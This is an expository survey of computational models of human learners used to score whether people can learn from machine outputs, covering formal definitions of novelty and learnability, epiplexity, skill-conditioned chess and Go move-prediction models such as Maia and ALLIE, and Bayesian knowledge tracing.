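# Computational models of human learners for scoring whether people can learn from machine outputs

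## What it means for a person to learn from a machine's output

A computational model of a human learner is a program that simulates a person learning something. Educational software uses such models to choose a pupil's next exercise, and game designers use them to guess how hard a level will be before anyone has played it. A newer use is to judge what other machines produce. Game-playing programs, theorem provers and language models produce strategies, puzzles, proofs and explanations much faster than anyone can test them on people. A learner model can give a quick first guess at which of these contain ideas people could learn and which will stay opaque to nearly everyone.

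An *artifact* is anything a machine produces that a person might learn from. An *observer* is the person or system that sees the artifacts and tries to predict or learn from them. A *learner model* is a computer model that takes a human observer's place to score artifacts. The score should track *learnability*, which is how much an observer's predictions or performance improve after studying the artifacts. Much of the difficulty in this subject arises because predictions and performance can improve separately.

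### Novelty and learnability as inequalities

The most explicit definition of learnability comes from research on open-endedness, the study of systems that, like biological evolution, keep producing new things. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as open-ended for a given observer if and only if its sequence of artifacts is novel to that observer and the observer can learn from it.

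Their set-up has few parts. A system $S$ produces artifacts $X_1, X_2, X_3$ and so on, one per time step. An observer $O$ who has seen the first $t$ of them holds a statistical model, $\hat{X}_t$, that predicts any later artifact $X_T$. A loss function measures how badly the prediction misses, and $\ell(t,T)$ stands for the loss on artifact $T$ of an observer whose study stopped at artifact $t$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over whatever randomness the system contains. Novelty is then the condition

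$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

Freeze the observer's knowledge at time $t$ and pick any later artifact $T$. However badly the frozen observer predicts it, some artifact $T'$ still further on is harder to predict. Learnability is the condition

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

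Here the artifact stays fixed and the amount of study varies. An observer who has seen the history up to $t'$ must predict artifact $T$ better than one who has seen it only up to an earlier time $t$.

Two imaginary televisions show why the definition requires both novelty and learnability. The first shows uniform random noise. It is learnable for a while, since the observer's model gets closer to the uniform distribution. Once the model matches that distribution, no later screen is harder to predict than any other, so the output is no longer novel. On the second television, someone uses a remote control to keep switching to a new, arbitrary distribution. Each switch may surprise the observer, so the output is novel. But it isn't learnable, because earlier channels carry no information about the next one, and watching longer does not in general lower the loss.

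The loss determines what counts as worth learning. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a research student who reads another laboratory's papers. The student attends to the method and ignores the font, so errors about the font should not increase the loss. The only restriction is that the observer must fix the loss before encountering the system. Otherwise, an observer could replace the system's artifacts with more convenient ones and call those learnable.

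Not every paper requires both novelty and learnability. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) requires only that a process keep producing things that are new to an observer, so white noise could qualify. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) hypothesizes instead that the novelty condition is redundant, because learning that never stagnates already requires a supply of new information. Learnability is the condition that matters for scoring artifacts on behalf of people, but as written it is too strict for any human to satisfy, since every extra artifact has to help with every later one. Hughes and colleagues also sketch a weaker version, in which the probability that further study fails to lower the loss only has to stay below some small $\delta$.

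### A worked example with log loss

When the artifact is a machine's choice among options, a natural loss is *log loss*. If the observer gave probability $p$ to the option the machine then chose, the loss is $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. The loss is one bit when $p$ is one half, and it rises by one bit each time $p$ halves.

Suppose a chess player estimates the probability that a machine would play each legal move in a position. Before studying the machine's play, the player gives its actual move a probability of 0.10, for a loss of 3.32 bits. The player then studies 20 positions with the machine's moves. On a new position of the same kind, the player gives the machine's move a probability of 0.40, for a loss of 1.32 bits. The measured learnability is the 2-bit drop in loss. A real test would average over many positions, because one good prediction could be luck. The positions have to be new, because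 otherwise the test would measure memory.

If a machine picks uniformly among 30 legal moves, a player who knows this can do no better than give each move a probability of 1/30. The loss is 4.91 bits, however many examples the player studies. At the other extreme, if a machine only ever makes obvious recaptures, the player might give its move a probability of 0.95 before study and 0.99 after. There is hardly anything to learn, so the loss falls only from 0.07 bits to 0.01.

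A player who wrongly expects the random machine to play sensibly might put a probability of 0.30 on each of three good-looking moves and split the remaining 0.10 among the other 27. That player's average loss is about 7.4 bits. Once the player learns that the moves are random, which is all there is to learn, the loss drops to 4.91 bits. This fall of 2.5 bits is larger than the fall for the genuine strategy, so a score based on the raw fall in loss will sometimes rank a random machine above one with a real strategy.

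### Quality, novelty, simplicity and difficulty

Learnability has to be measured separately from quality, even though quality is easier to measure. A program that always plays the alphabetically first legal move is worthless but almost perfectly learnable. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, is an example of the opposite. Hughes and colleagues argue that at some point in training it stops being learnable for an average Go player, who cannot work out how to use such a strange style. Strong play can also be learnable. They cite adversarial searches that found ways to beat reimplementations of AlphaZero, some of the strongest Go programs, using strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn.

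*Seeking the Unfamiliar but Memorable* (Ren, 2026) tested novelty more directly. It paired an image generator with an observer, a small network already trained to reconstruct handwritten digits. The observer's error on first seeing an image measured unfamiliarity, and the drop in error after a few steps of training on that image alone measured learnability. Korean characters and noise-blended digits gave similar first errors, but the error dropped much more for the characters. When Ren pushed the generator away from familiar digits without regard to learning, the images became stranger and the observer's error after practice stayed about where it had started.

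Ren's observer also had the problem of the random machine. The raw drop in error overvalued noisy images, because their error starts high and has a lot of room to fall. Ren corrected this by multiplying the drop by two factors, one that favours a moderate first error and one that favours a low final error. Dividing the drop by the first error made the scores worse and ranked familiar images above structured new ones.

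Neither simplicity nor difficulty measures learnability. A short rule can generate output that nobody can predict, as the random-number generators in ordinary computers do. Difficulty describes how an observer performs at one moment, whereas learnability describes a change in performance. A beginner may fail at two puzzles equally often, even though one can be solved with a trick that takes five minutes to teach and the other requires long calculation every time.

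### Predicting the machine and doing better oneself

The chess player in the example got better at guessing the machine's moves, but that doesn't necessarily mean the player got better at chess. Someone may learn that the machine will sacrifice a knight in a given position without knowing how to continue once the opponent accepts the sacrifice. It's also possible to learn a general lesson about king safety and win more games without getting better at guessing exact moves.

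Hughes and colleagues switch between prediction and performance when they discuss AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program. They count it as novel because it played moves that human professionals would have thought improbable, which concerns prediction. They count it as learnable because people who study its play improve their win rate against it, which concerns performance. Their definition permits this, since the observer may choose any loss, but measuring one with a learner model does not measure the other.

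The performance side has an older tradition behind it. In 1988 the machine-learning pioneer Donald Michie distinguished three grades of learning program, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recounts. A weak learner improves its own predictions from data, and a strong one also states what it has learned in explicit symbols. An ultra-strong learner conveys this to people in a form that makes them perform better than they would have done by studying the data alone. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, write the last requirement as a difference between two groups of people:

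$$E_{ex} = \tau_{ex} - \tau_h.$$

Here $\tau_h$ is the average score on new cases for people who studied only examples, and $\tau_{ex}$ is the average score for people who studied the machine's explanation. The comparison with self-study matters because the gain in a plain before-and-after test includes what people would have learned from practice anyway.

Ai and colleagues then ran the experiment, in which people had to find a fault in an electrical circuit. The best test in this task is the one that splits the possible faults most evenly. Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 studied alone, 62 received explanations that language models had written from a machine-learned strategy, and 42 received short explanations by experts. Language models acting as judges had rated explanations from this automated process above the hand-crafted templates of earlier studies. But the people who read the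 automated explanations did no better than those who studied alone, either on circuits or on two related tasks. Among the 56 participants who had started well, those who read the expert explanations did better than those who studied alone, by about one standard deviation on circuits, though this result comes from an exploratory subgroup analysis. The groups were small enough that the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but the judges' ratings did not predict the outcome.

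Learning from a machine's output can also make people worse at a task. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), lessons drawn from a machine-learned theory sometimes lowered people's scores on new cases. Asking people to predict what a machine will do is a risky substitute for watching them do the task. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) found that these prediction tasks shift attention toward the AI, so the results may not match how well people decide with its help. People's preferences were no better a guide, since they preferred and trusted an AI that gave deductive explanations but caught more of its errors when the explanations were inductive.

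### The proxy observer and the argument from oversight

Testing every candidate on people is impractical when a system generates thousands an hour. Hughes and colleagues therefore propose a *proxy observer*, a model inside the generating system that steers it toward artifacts the true observer, outside the system, will find novel and learnable. Earlier systems were steered by simple quantities such as an agent's own prediction error. Hughes and colleagues expect large models trained on human data to better approximate what people find new and interesting. Ren's reconstruction network is a small working example, since its learning progress feeds directly back into the generator. AlphaGo is also an example in a sense, because during training it served as its own opponent and learned from what its search found. It also shows the weakness of relying on a proxy, since an average Go player often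 could not learn from the same output that AlphaGo could.

Hughes and colleagues care about this partly for safety reasons. People can direct and correct an open-ended system only if they understand, at least in part, why its new artifacts matter, and this gets harder as the artifacts grow more complex. If people lose that understanding, their oversight is no longer informed. They also can no longer learn from the system, so by the definition it is no longer open-ended for them. Hughes and colleagues conclude that any such system worth building must help its human observers keep understanding what it produces.

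Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) start from the same definition in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* but are less hopeful. Novelty guarantees that some later artifact will always be harder to predict than those seen so far, so passing a safety check today may be little evidence about what comes later. The mathematics supports this concern, and requiring learnability does not remove it. Suppose the loss on artifact $T$ after studying $t$ artifacts is $T - t/2$ bits. More study always helps and later artifacts are always harder, so the artifacts are both learnable and novel. Yet an observer who has studied every earlier artifact faces a loss of 5.5 bits at the tenth and 50.5 at the hundredth. People could learn from every artifact and still get steadily worse at predicting the next one. The oversight argument is right that people need to be able to learn from what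 these systems make, but overseers also need the remaining loss to be small, which the definition does not require.

### Epiplexity

A different approach asks how much learnable structure a body of data contains for any observer with a limited computing budget. The motivating puzzle is again AlphaZero. The rules of chess and the training algorithm are both short, so classical information theory implies that the trained network contains almost no information beyond them. An observer with unlimited computation could indeed regenerate it all. Nobody has unlimited computation, and Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, build that limit into the measure. Among all programs $P$ that run within a set time and assign probabilities to the data $X$, they take the one that minimizes

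$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right].$$

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the expected log loss, the part of the data that the program leaves unexplained. *Epiplexity* is the length of the program that minimizes their sum. Pure noise scores low because a very short program ("everything is equally likely") does as well as any other. A simple repeating pattern also scores low because a short program captures all of it. High epiplexity requires structure that takes a long program to describe, and describing it must reduce the loss by more than it lengthens the program.

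In practice, Finzi and colleagues train a neural network on the data and measure the area between its loss curve and its final loss. This gives a rough estimate, which they back with a slower, more rigorous method. In the chess example, the same area would be about 20 bits if the player's loss had fallen in a straight line from 3.32 to 1.32 bits over the 20 positions.

Their clearest demonstration uses cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that update by a fixed rule. Language models had to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 updates. Under rule 15, the loss dropped at once and could fall no further. Under rule 30, it never fell. Under rule 54, it fell gradually throughout training, and only this rule produced high epiplexity, although the three rules are equally short. The order of presentation also matters. With enough computing power, models extracted more structure from chess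 games when they saw the final board first and had to work out the moves than when they saw the moves first.

A limit on computation is a poor description of a human learner. The definition uses the best program that fits the budget, but people do not find the best program. The automaton experiments used 100 million tokens, whereas a person might look at 20 examples. Prior knowledge also matters. A grandmaster and a beginner have brains of roughly equal speed but learn very different things from the same game because of what they already know. People also forget. Hughes and colleagues imagine someone reading through Wikipedia who has forgotten the definition of a derivative by the time they reach the chain rule, so a longer history no longer helps. Finzi and colleagues note that a limit on memory, or on the kind of model, could replace the limit on time, and they define a version that takes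 prior information as given. These changes could represent human limitations, but someone still has to measure those limitations and add them to the definition.

A high score also doesn't show that the structure is useful. *Compositional Objectives* (Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian, 2026) constructs two encodings of the same inputs that score identically on an approximation to epiplexity, although one permits perfect classification and the other only guessing. In the paper's experiments on image models, the encoding that an observer predicted best was less accurate on most classification tests than one it predicted much worse. These observers were machines, and each method had only two training runs, but the human studies found the same difference between what is predictable and what is useful.

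### Four things a learner model can predict

Models of human learners differ most in what they predict. Some predict what a person *does*, such as the move a club player will choose in a given position. Some estimate what a person *knows*, such as whether the player's past answers suggest an understanding of a certain kind of endgame. Others predict what a person *comes to know*, here meaning how the player's choices will change after seeing 20 of the machine's examples. A fourth group predicts what a person *infers* while watching the machine, such as which side of the board it is preparing to attack. Only a model of what a person comes to know predicts learnability directly. In the chess example, a perfect model of what the player does today would give the 0.10 but not the 0.40.

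## Predicting the moves of players at a given skill in chess and Go

The most developed learner models predict what a person does, and most of them come from chess. By 2020 people were playing more than a million games a day on Lichess, a free website that publishes every move, the time on each clock and the players' ratings. A rating rises with wins and falls with losses. A Lichess player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about 75% of the time, and the average rating in 2020 was a little over 1500. The standard measure of a model of these players is *move-matching accuracy*, the share of positions in which the model's top prediction is the move the person played.

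### Why strong engines predict people poorly

For years, people usually made a program play at a human level by weakening a strong one. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested whether a weakened engine also plays the moves humans play. They used nine test sets of about 500,000 positions each, one for each 100-point rating band from the 1100s to the 1900s. They excluded opening moves, which people memorize, and moves made with under 30 seconds left.

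Stockfish, a leading engine, matched between 33% and 41% of human moves, depending on how many moves ahead it could look. Every version matched strong players better than weak ones. One of the strongest versions predicted weak players best, even though it played far better than they did. Leela, an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's design, reached 46%. Stopping its training early produced weaker versions, but they did not play like weaker people. One matched 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

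Two players can lose equally often but make different mistakes. An engine that looks four moves ahead never overlooks a two-move trick, whereas a beginner often overlooks one but may still choose a sensible plan.

### Training on the human move

Maia uses the same type of neural network as Leela but learns to predict the move a human played next, whereas AlphaZero's network learns which move is best. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained nine separate Maia networks, one per rating band, on 12 million games each.

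The best of the nine Maia networks predicted 52.9% of moves correctly. The worst result, from the network for 1900-rated players predicting the moves of 1100-rated players, was 46%, which equaled the best any earlier engine had done at any rating. Each network's accuracy peaked near its own rating band and fell for players rated higher or lower. This is useful for scoring artifacts because the scorer has to choose a *reference observer*, the kind of person whose learning the score should reflect, and Maia made it possible to choose one by rating.

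But nine separately trained networks don't make consistent predictions across skill levels. In a given position, they might predict that players at one level will find the right move, players at the next level will blunder, and players at the level after that will find it again. In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) replaced them with a single network that takes both players' ratings as input. This approach, called *skill conditioning*, gives a model a rating so that it imitates people at that level. Maia-2 sorts ratings into eleven bands and learns an *embedding*, a list of numbers, for each. The embeddings of the player and the opponent enter the layers that determine how heavily to weigh each feature of the position. All levels share the rest of the network, so what it learns from one level carries over to the others.

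Tang and colleagues checked whether the probability of the correct move rose at every step up in rating. It did in about 27% of positions for Maia-2 and about 1% for the original Maia. Changing the player's own rating changed the predicted move up to 22% of the time, while changing the opponent's rating changed it at most 6% of the time.

### Interpolating between a weak and a strong player

Bands have a drawback. A model that uses them treats players rated 1510 and 1590 as identical and may then jump at 1600. ALLIE, which Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, instead learns just two embeddings, one for a weak player and one for a strong player, and mixes them. Maia-3, from Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, does the same with endpoints at 0 and 5000. For a player rated $k$ the embedding is

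$$e_k = \gamma\, e_{\text{weak}} + (1-\gamma)\, e_{\text{strong}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{5000-k}{5000}.$$

For a player rated 1500, $\gamma$ is 3500/5000, or 0.70, so the embedding is 70% $e_{\text{weak}}$ and 30% $e_{\text{strong}}$. Maia-3's embeddings have 128 numbers, but suppose they had two, with $e_{\text{weak}} = (1, 0)$ and $e_{\text{strong}} = (-1, 2)$. The 1500 player's embedding would be $(0.40, 0.60)$ and a 1600 player's $(0.36, 0.64)$. Each extra 100 points moves the input the same distance along a straight line. The predicted moves need not change evenly, because the later layers can learn a nonlinear response to that input from the data.

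The endpoints of 0 and 5000 only define the line, since nobody on Lichess has either rating. The training data cover only the range where people play. Monroe and colleagues balanced their training games across rating bands from below 600 to above 2600, so the model's predictions for a 3500-rated human would be extrapolations.

### Accuracy and the move history

Monroe and colleagues compared the models on a test set that Zhang and colleagues had assembled, 884,049 positions from fast "blitz" games.

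| Model | Accuracy | Parameters | Game history as input | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia-3 | 57.1% | 79 million | previous 7 positions | no |
| ALLIE with search | 55.9% | 355 million | whole game so far | yes |
| ALLIE without search | 55.7% | 355 million | whole game so far | no |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% | 23 million | none | no |
| Maia (nearest of nine) | 51.6% | 92 million in all | previous 12 single moves | no |

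The bottom two rows may slightly understate how well Maia-2 and Maia predict moves. Tang and colleagues trained Maia-2 on slower games than these. Both later papers list Maia as using only the current position, but Maia's own paper describes giving it the previous six moves by each side and reports that this raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points. If the later comparison left out those moves, Maia's 51.6% is too low. GPT-3.5, a general language model not designed for chess, scored 53.7% on the same positions when Zhang and colleagues gave it the moves of the game as text.

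Knowing the earlier moves of a chess game seems to help predict the next one, even though the current position in principle contains nearly everything a player needs to choose it. Tang and colleagues left history out because they assumed it has little effect on people, but the accuracy of a small version of Maia-3 rose from 54.0% to 55.4% when it received seven earlier positions. Increasing that to 31 positions added nothing. In *Otter*, Kumar S (2026) found a gain of 5.2 points from the last 20 moves and another 2.4 from the time control and the clock. Otter's gains start from an unusually weak baseline of 47.6%, and its final 55.2% comes from a different test set of slower games, so it doesn't belong in the table.

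Move history helps most in predicting the moves of weak players, and Monroe and colleagues suggest that this is because it reveals something about who is playing. When the artifact being scored is a puzzle, there is no move history, so a model that relies on it loses some accuracy. And if the reference observer is a typical 1500 player, clues about one individual's habits are irrelevant.

Accuracy also seems to have a ceiling. Monroe and colleagues found that for weaker players it levels off at around 50% however large the model. Even the same person doesn't always play the same move in the same position. A model's first choice for a novice will therefore be wrong about half the time, so a useful score has to draw on the probabilities the model gives to all the possible moves.

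### Blunders

Kumar S reports, without giving figures, that Otter systematically underpredicts blunders, and says that earlier models do too. Kumar S explains that blunders are rare, so they have little influence on training. I can think of a simpler cause that applies even to a perfectly trained model.

Suppose 45% of players find the sound move and the other 55% make one of eleven different mistakes, 5% each. The sound move is still the most likely one, so a model that always predicts the most likely move never predicts an error here, even though most players make one.

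The same averaging can make a model stronger than the players it imitates. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) note in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* that the weakest Maia networks seem to outplay the people they imitate when the networks always choose the most likely move, because individual mistakes cancel out. A learner model built this way would have less difficulty with artifacts than real novices do.

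One remedy is to add up the probabilities of all the bad moves. Another is to predict error directly. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained a separate network to predict whether a player would blunder, without having to predict which blunder. They defined a blunder as a move that cuts the chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. They trained another network to predict whether a large share of players would make a mistake in positions that hundreds of people had faced, which is closer to what a puzzle designer needs.

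### The dispute over search

Strong engines choose moves by *tree search*, which means playing out possible continuations and comparing the results. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that search made Maia worse at predicting human moves, even though people also look ahead. Letting it explore just ten continuations cut its accuracy by 5 to 10 points, so they dropped search.

Jacob and colleagues got a different result from the same networks by controlling how far search could pull the model away from human habits. Let $\tau$ be the probabilities that Maia gives to the moves in position $s$, and let $Q(s,a)$ be the estimated value of playing move $a$. The search then approximately finds the new probabilities $\pi$ that maximize

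$$\sum_a Q(s,a)\,\pi(a) \;-\; \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau \,\|\, \pi).$$

The first term rewards good moves. The second is a penalty that is zero when $\pi$ equals $\tau$ and grows as they diverge. Lowering $\lambda$ moves the model away from Maia and toward the moves the search rates highest.

In a position with two moves, A and B, Maia might give A a probability of 0.60 and B 0.40, while search values A at 0.45 and B at 0.55. With $\lambda = 1$, the probability of B rises only to 0.42, so A remains the predicted move. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it rises to 0.63, and B becomes the predicted move. Mild regularized search therefore changes the predicted move only when Maia's probabilities are nearly equal or the difference in value is large.

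Jacob and colleagues tried five strengths of this pull toward the human policy, with 50 continuations per move.

| Model and players | No search | Best setting | Loosest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, rated 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Maia, rated 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Maia, rated 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go network, professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

Loose search lowered accuracy in every case, consistent with the original Maia result. Mild search raised accuracy, but only barely for players rated 1100. The likely explanation is that stronger players calculate more, so a model of them gains more from search.

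ALLIE predicts the next move, the likely result and how long a person would think, and it searches in proportion to that time. Over the whole test set, the search raised move-matching accuracy by only 0.2 points, and the benefit appeared at ratings of about 2300 and above. The effect on playing strength was far larger. Zhang and colleagues had versions of ALLIE and Maia play 7,483 games against 2,412 people. Against opponents rated about 2500, ALLIE performed at 2136 without search and at 2528 with it. Move-matching accuracy barely reflects this difference, presumably because a few critical moves decide a game and the measure counts every move equally.

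### Go and the limits of calculation

For Go, the developer of KataGo, a leading open-source engine, released a network in 2024 that predicts human moves given a player's rank and, for professionals, the year. KataGo can also combine this network with its search to play in a human style. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) used the network to test in Go an idea first developed for chess.

Matilda corrects the output of a model of human play without changing the model itself. In chess, it takes Maia-3's 16 most likely moves, Stockfish evaluates each, and a small network learns how much to raise or lower their probabilities. This cut log loss by only about half a percent for players rated 2500 to 2800, but by 4% at 2800 to 2900, 12% at 2900 to 3000 and 22% above 3000. To isolate the effect of search, Carlson trained pairs of models that differed only in whether they received Stockfish's evaluations.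 The evaluations helped most where Maia-3's top move had a tactical flaw and the human avoided it. The test set had to be filtered carefully, because engine accounts and rule-breakers made up at least three quarters of the unfiltered data above 3000.

In Go, search evaluations improved predictions for professionals by 1.8% on games from 2014–15 and by 2.2% on games from 2025. The similarity suggests that the professionals were calculating rather than recalling moves learned from engines, since few of the earlier games could reflect study with superhuman engines. For amateurs the effect was about zero, but these were strong amateurs, ranked 5 dan and above, and Carlson gave the chess model no search evaluations below 2500. The evidence that search adds little for ordinary players therefore comes mainly from Jacob and colleagues, who found small gains at 1100 and 1500. Search is probably unnecessary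 for modelling a club player but is needed for modelling a grandmaster.

### Models of individual players

Players with the same rating can have different weaknesses. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022) made personal models of 400 players by further training a Maia network on each player's games. These models were on average 4 to 5 percentage points more accurate than the nearest ordinary Maia. Given 100 games by one player, the researchers could use the models to identify the player 98% of the time, and slightly more often when they used only the blunders.

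The method needs a lot of data. With 40,000 games per player, accuracy rose from 52.8% to 58.0%. With 5,000 it rose from 53.2% to 55.0%, and with 1,000 it fell below the ordinary model's. Carlson uses much less data by learning only 32 numbers per player and leaving everything else fixed. That approach matches the ordinary model after roughly two games, but the gains beyond that are small, with log loss falling by about 1% for club players.

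McIlroy-Young and colleagues propose using personal models to choose training material. A good practice position would be one where the player blundered, the personal model gave that blunder a high probability, and a model of other players gave it a low one. For example, if a player keeps allowing the same knight fork, the personal model might give the losing move a probability of 0.40 and the model of other players 0.08. The mistake is a habit that most other players avoid, so it is probably fixable.

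The paper does not test this on people, and the last step is the weakest. If other players avoid a mistake, it is avoidable, but that doesn't show how quickly this player could stop making it. The paper also compares personal models with the Maia trained on 1900-rated players, and an error that is rare at that level may be ordinary among players rated 1200. A model at the player's own level would therefore be better at finding personal habits.

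### Agents built for weaker partners

A model of weaker players can also help to build machines whose moves those players can use. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) describes two team games in which a strong program plays on the same team as Maia 1100, the version trained on the weakest players. In both games, a brilliant move hurts the team if Maia cannot follow it up. In the tag-team game, a coin flip before each move decides which partner plays it. In "hand and brain", the strong program names a type of piece and Maia chooses a move for a piece of that type.

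They built three kinds of partner. One runs a tree search using only Maia's predictions and evaluations. Another looks a short way ahead and averages over what its partner might do. The third is Leela with further training on the team games. All three beat teams led by ordinary Leela. The look-ahead agent did best at tag-team, scoring 66%, and the Maia-based search did best at hand and brain, scoring 60%. In ordinary chess against Leela, these two agents scored 14% and 0.5%, respectively. Maia itself made a poor senior partner, so weakness alone doesn't explain the agents' success.

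In the tag-team games, the look-ahead agent's own moves lost an average of 1.37 percentage points of winning chance, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. But its Maia partner lost 3.37 points per move, while the Maia on Leela's team lost 4.21. Some of that gap came from the agent setting traps for the opposing Maia rather than helping its partner.

Hamade and colleagues suggest treating a move as interpretable if and only if a weaker player can find a good way to continue after it. By this definition, a knight sacrifice that a student can predict but not follow up is not interpretable. The definition still measures what the weaker player can do now, not what they could learn. Nothing in the set-up allowed Maia 1100 to learn, so it was no better at chess after a thousand games with a helpful partner. The agents were also tested with Maia 1100, the same partner they had prepared for, so the results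 don't establish that a human beginner would benefit.

### Scoring what lies just above a player's level

Skill-conditioned models do offer a rough guide to what a player might learn next. Take a position with a known best move, and let $p_r$ be the probability that the model gives that move for a player rated $r$. A simple score for a player rated 1500 is $p_{1700} - p_{1500}$. It is high when players at 1500 usually miss the move and players a little stronger often find it. Here are three invented positions:

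| Position | $p_{1500}$ | $p_{1700}$ | Difference | Fall in log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine recapture | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.03 | 0.05 bits |
| Two-move fork | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 bit |
| Quiet sacrifice | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.58 bits |

The fork ranks highest on both measures, but their rankings of the sacrifice differ. Log loss ranks the sacrifice well above the recapture, even though 97% of the stronger players miss the sacrifice too. The plain difference is therefore safer for choosing practice material.

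The score needs a model whose predictions change smoothly with rating. In the original Maia, $p_{1700}$ and $p_{1500}$ come from different networks, so much of the difference between them could be noise. Maia-2 is better, but its predicted probability of the correct move still doesn't rise steadily with rating in almost three quarters of positions. Some of these failures are probably tiny fluctuations, and in some positions stronger players do make more mistakes. Fitting a trend to the predictions at several ratings would be more reliable than subtracting one prediction from another.

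To score a machine's strategy, one could replace the best move with the machine's move and average over many positions. This works only for moves that some people already play. If a machine discovers an idea that no human uses, the predicted probability of its move stays near zero at every rating, and so does the score, even if a club player could learn the idea in an afternoon. The method therefore misses learnable ideas that are new to people, which are the ones most worth finding.

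### A cross-section is not a learner

Maia-2 captures how people at different ratings differ, although Tang and colleagues describe it as directly capturing how people improve. In its training data, each position is a separate example labelled with two ratings, and nothing links a player's games across years.

Suppose again that 25% of players at 1500 find the fork and 50% do at 1700. Perhaps everyone gradually gets better at spotting it as their rating rises. Perhaps a quarter of the players learn it suddenly and the rest never do. Or perhaps nobody learns it between 1500 and 1700, and players who already knew it were more likely to reach 1700. All three explanations fit the same two percentages, but they have very different implications for whether showing the fork to a 1500 player will help.

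The numbers also don't measure how much study it takes to improve. Raising a model's rating input from 1500 to 1700 makes it simulate a different, stronger player, with no record of what that player studied or for how long. Closing the gap might take a person an hour or three years. The models also have no input for the 20 examples of a machine's play that a student has just seen. ALLIE and Maia-3 take in earlier moves, but only from the game in progress.

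Existing models of individual players don't capture how a player learns. McIlroy-Young and colleagues chose players whose ratings had stayed stable, and they randomly split each person's games into training and test sets. KataGo's human network does include the year, but that tracks how professional play as a whole has changed. Lichess holds the complete histories of players with tens of thousands of games, which could be used to build a model of learning. Such a model would have to take each player's games in order and predict how their choices change after particular experiences.

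## Estimating what a learner knows from past answers

Unlike the chess models, educational software has followed individual learners over time since the early 1990s. *Knowledge tracing* means estimating what a learner knows from past answers to predict later ones. Corbett and Anderson (1994) set out the best-known method in *Knowledge tracing*, and it grew out of software for tutoring students in programming. For each programming rule, the software kept a running estimate of the probability that the student had learned it. These estimates determined when the student got extra practice and when they could move on.

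The method divides a subject into skills that people can learn separately. A chess course, for example, might treat knight forks and pins as two skills and use puzzles as the questions for each. Someone labels each question with its skill, and the model estimates each skill independently, so answers about forks don't change the estimate for pins. Real skills overlap, so this is an approximation, but it makes the model simple enough to work through by hand.

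### Bayesian knowledge tracing

Corbett and Anderson's method, *Bayesian knowledge tracing*, assumes that at any moment a student either knows a skill or doesn't. Four probabilities describe each skill. The *prior* is the chance that a student knows it at the start. The *learning rate*, $T$, is the chance that a student who doesn't know it learns it at one practice opportunity. The *slip* rate, $S$, is the chance that a student who knows it answers wrongly. The *guess* rate, $G$, is the chance that a student who doesn't know it answers correctly.

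Let $L$ be the current probability that the student knows the skill. Bayes' rule revises it after each answer:

$$L_{\text{correct}} = \frac{L(1-S)}{L(1-S)+(1-L)G}, \qquad L_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{LS}{LS+(1-L)(1-G)}.$$

The student may also have learned something from the practice, so the model adds a learning step. Writing $L_{\text{ans}}$ for whichever of the two values applies, the new estimate and the prediction for the next question are

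$$L_{\text{next}} = L_{\text{ans}} + (1-L_{\text{ans}})\,T, \qquad P(\text{next correct}) = L_{\text{next}}(1-S) + (1-L_{\text{next}})\,G.$$

For example, a skill might have a prior of 0.30, a learning rate of 0.20, a slip rate of 0.10 and a guess rate of 0.20. The probability that the student knows the skill and answers without slipping is 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27. The probability that the student doesn't know it but guesses correctly is 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14, so the total chance of a correct answer is 0.41. If the answer is correct, the probability that the student knew the skill rises to 0.27/0.41, or 0.66. The learning step raises it to 0.73, and the chance that the next answer will be correct is 0.73 × 0.90 + 0.27 × 0.20 = 0.71. A second correct answer would raise the estimate to 0.94 and a third to 0.99, above 0.95, a common mastery threshold.

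In the original model, students never forget a skill. Later versions add a fifth probability, $F$, that a student who knows the skill loses it between one question and the next. In the notation of *StanBKT* (Pradhan, Pei and colleagues, 2026), this changes only the learning step, where in the first term $L_{\text{ans}}$ becomes $L_{\text{ans}}(1-F)$.

### The expected rise in mastery

In the example, the estimate rose from 0.30 to 0.73. Most of that rise, from 0.30 to 0.66, comes from evidence about what the student may have already known. The remaining 0.07 represents what the student learned from the question.

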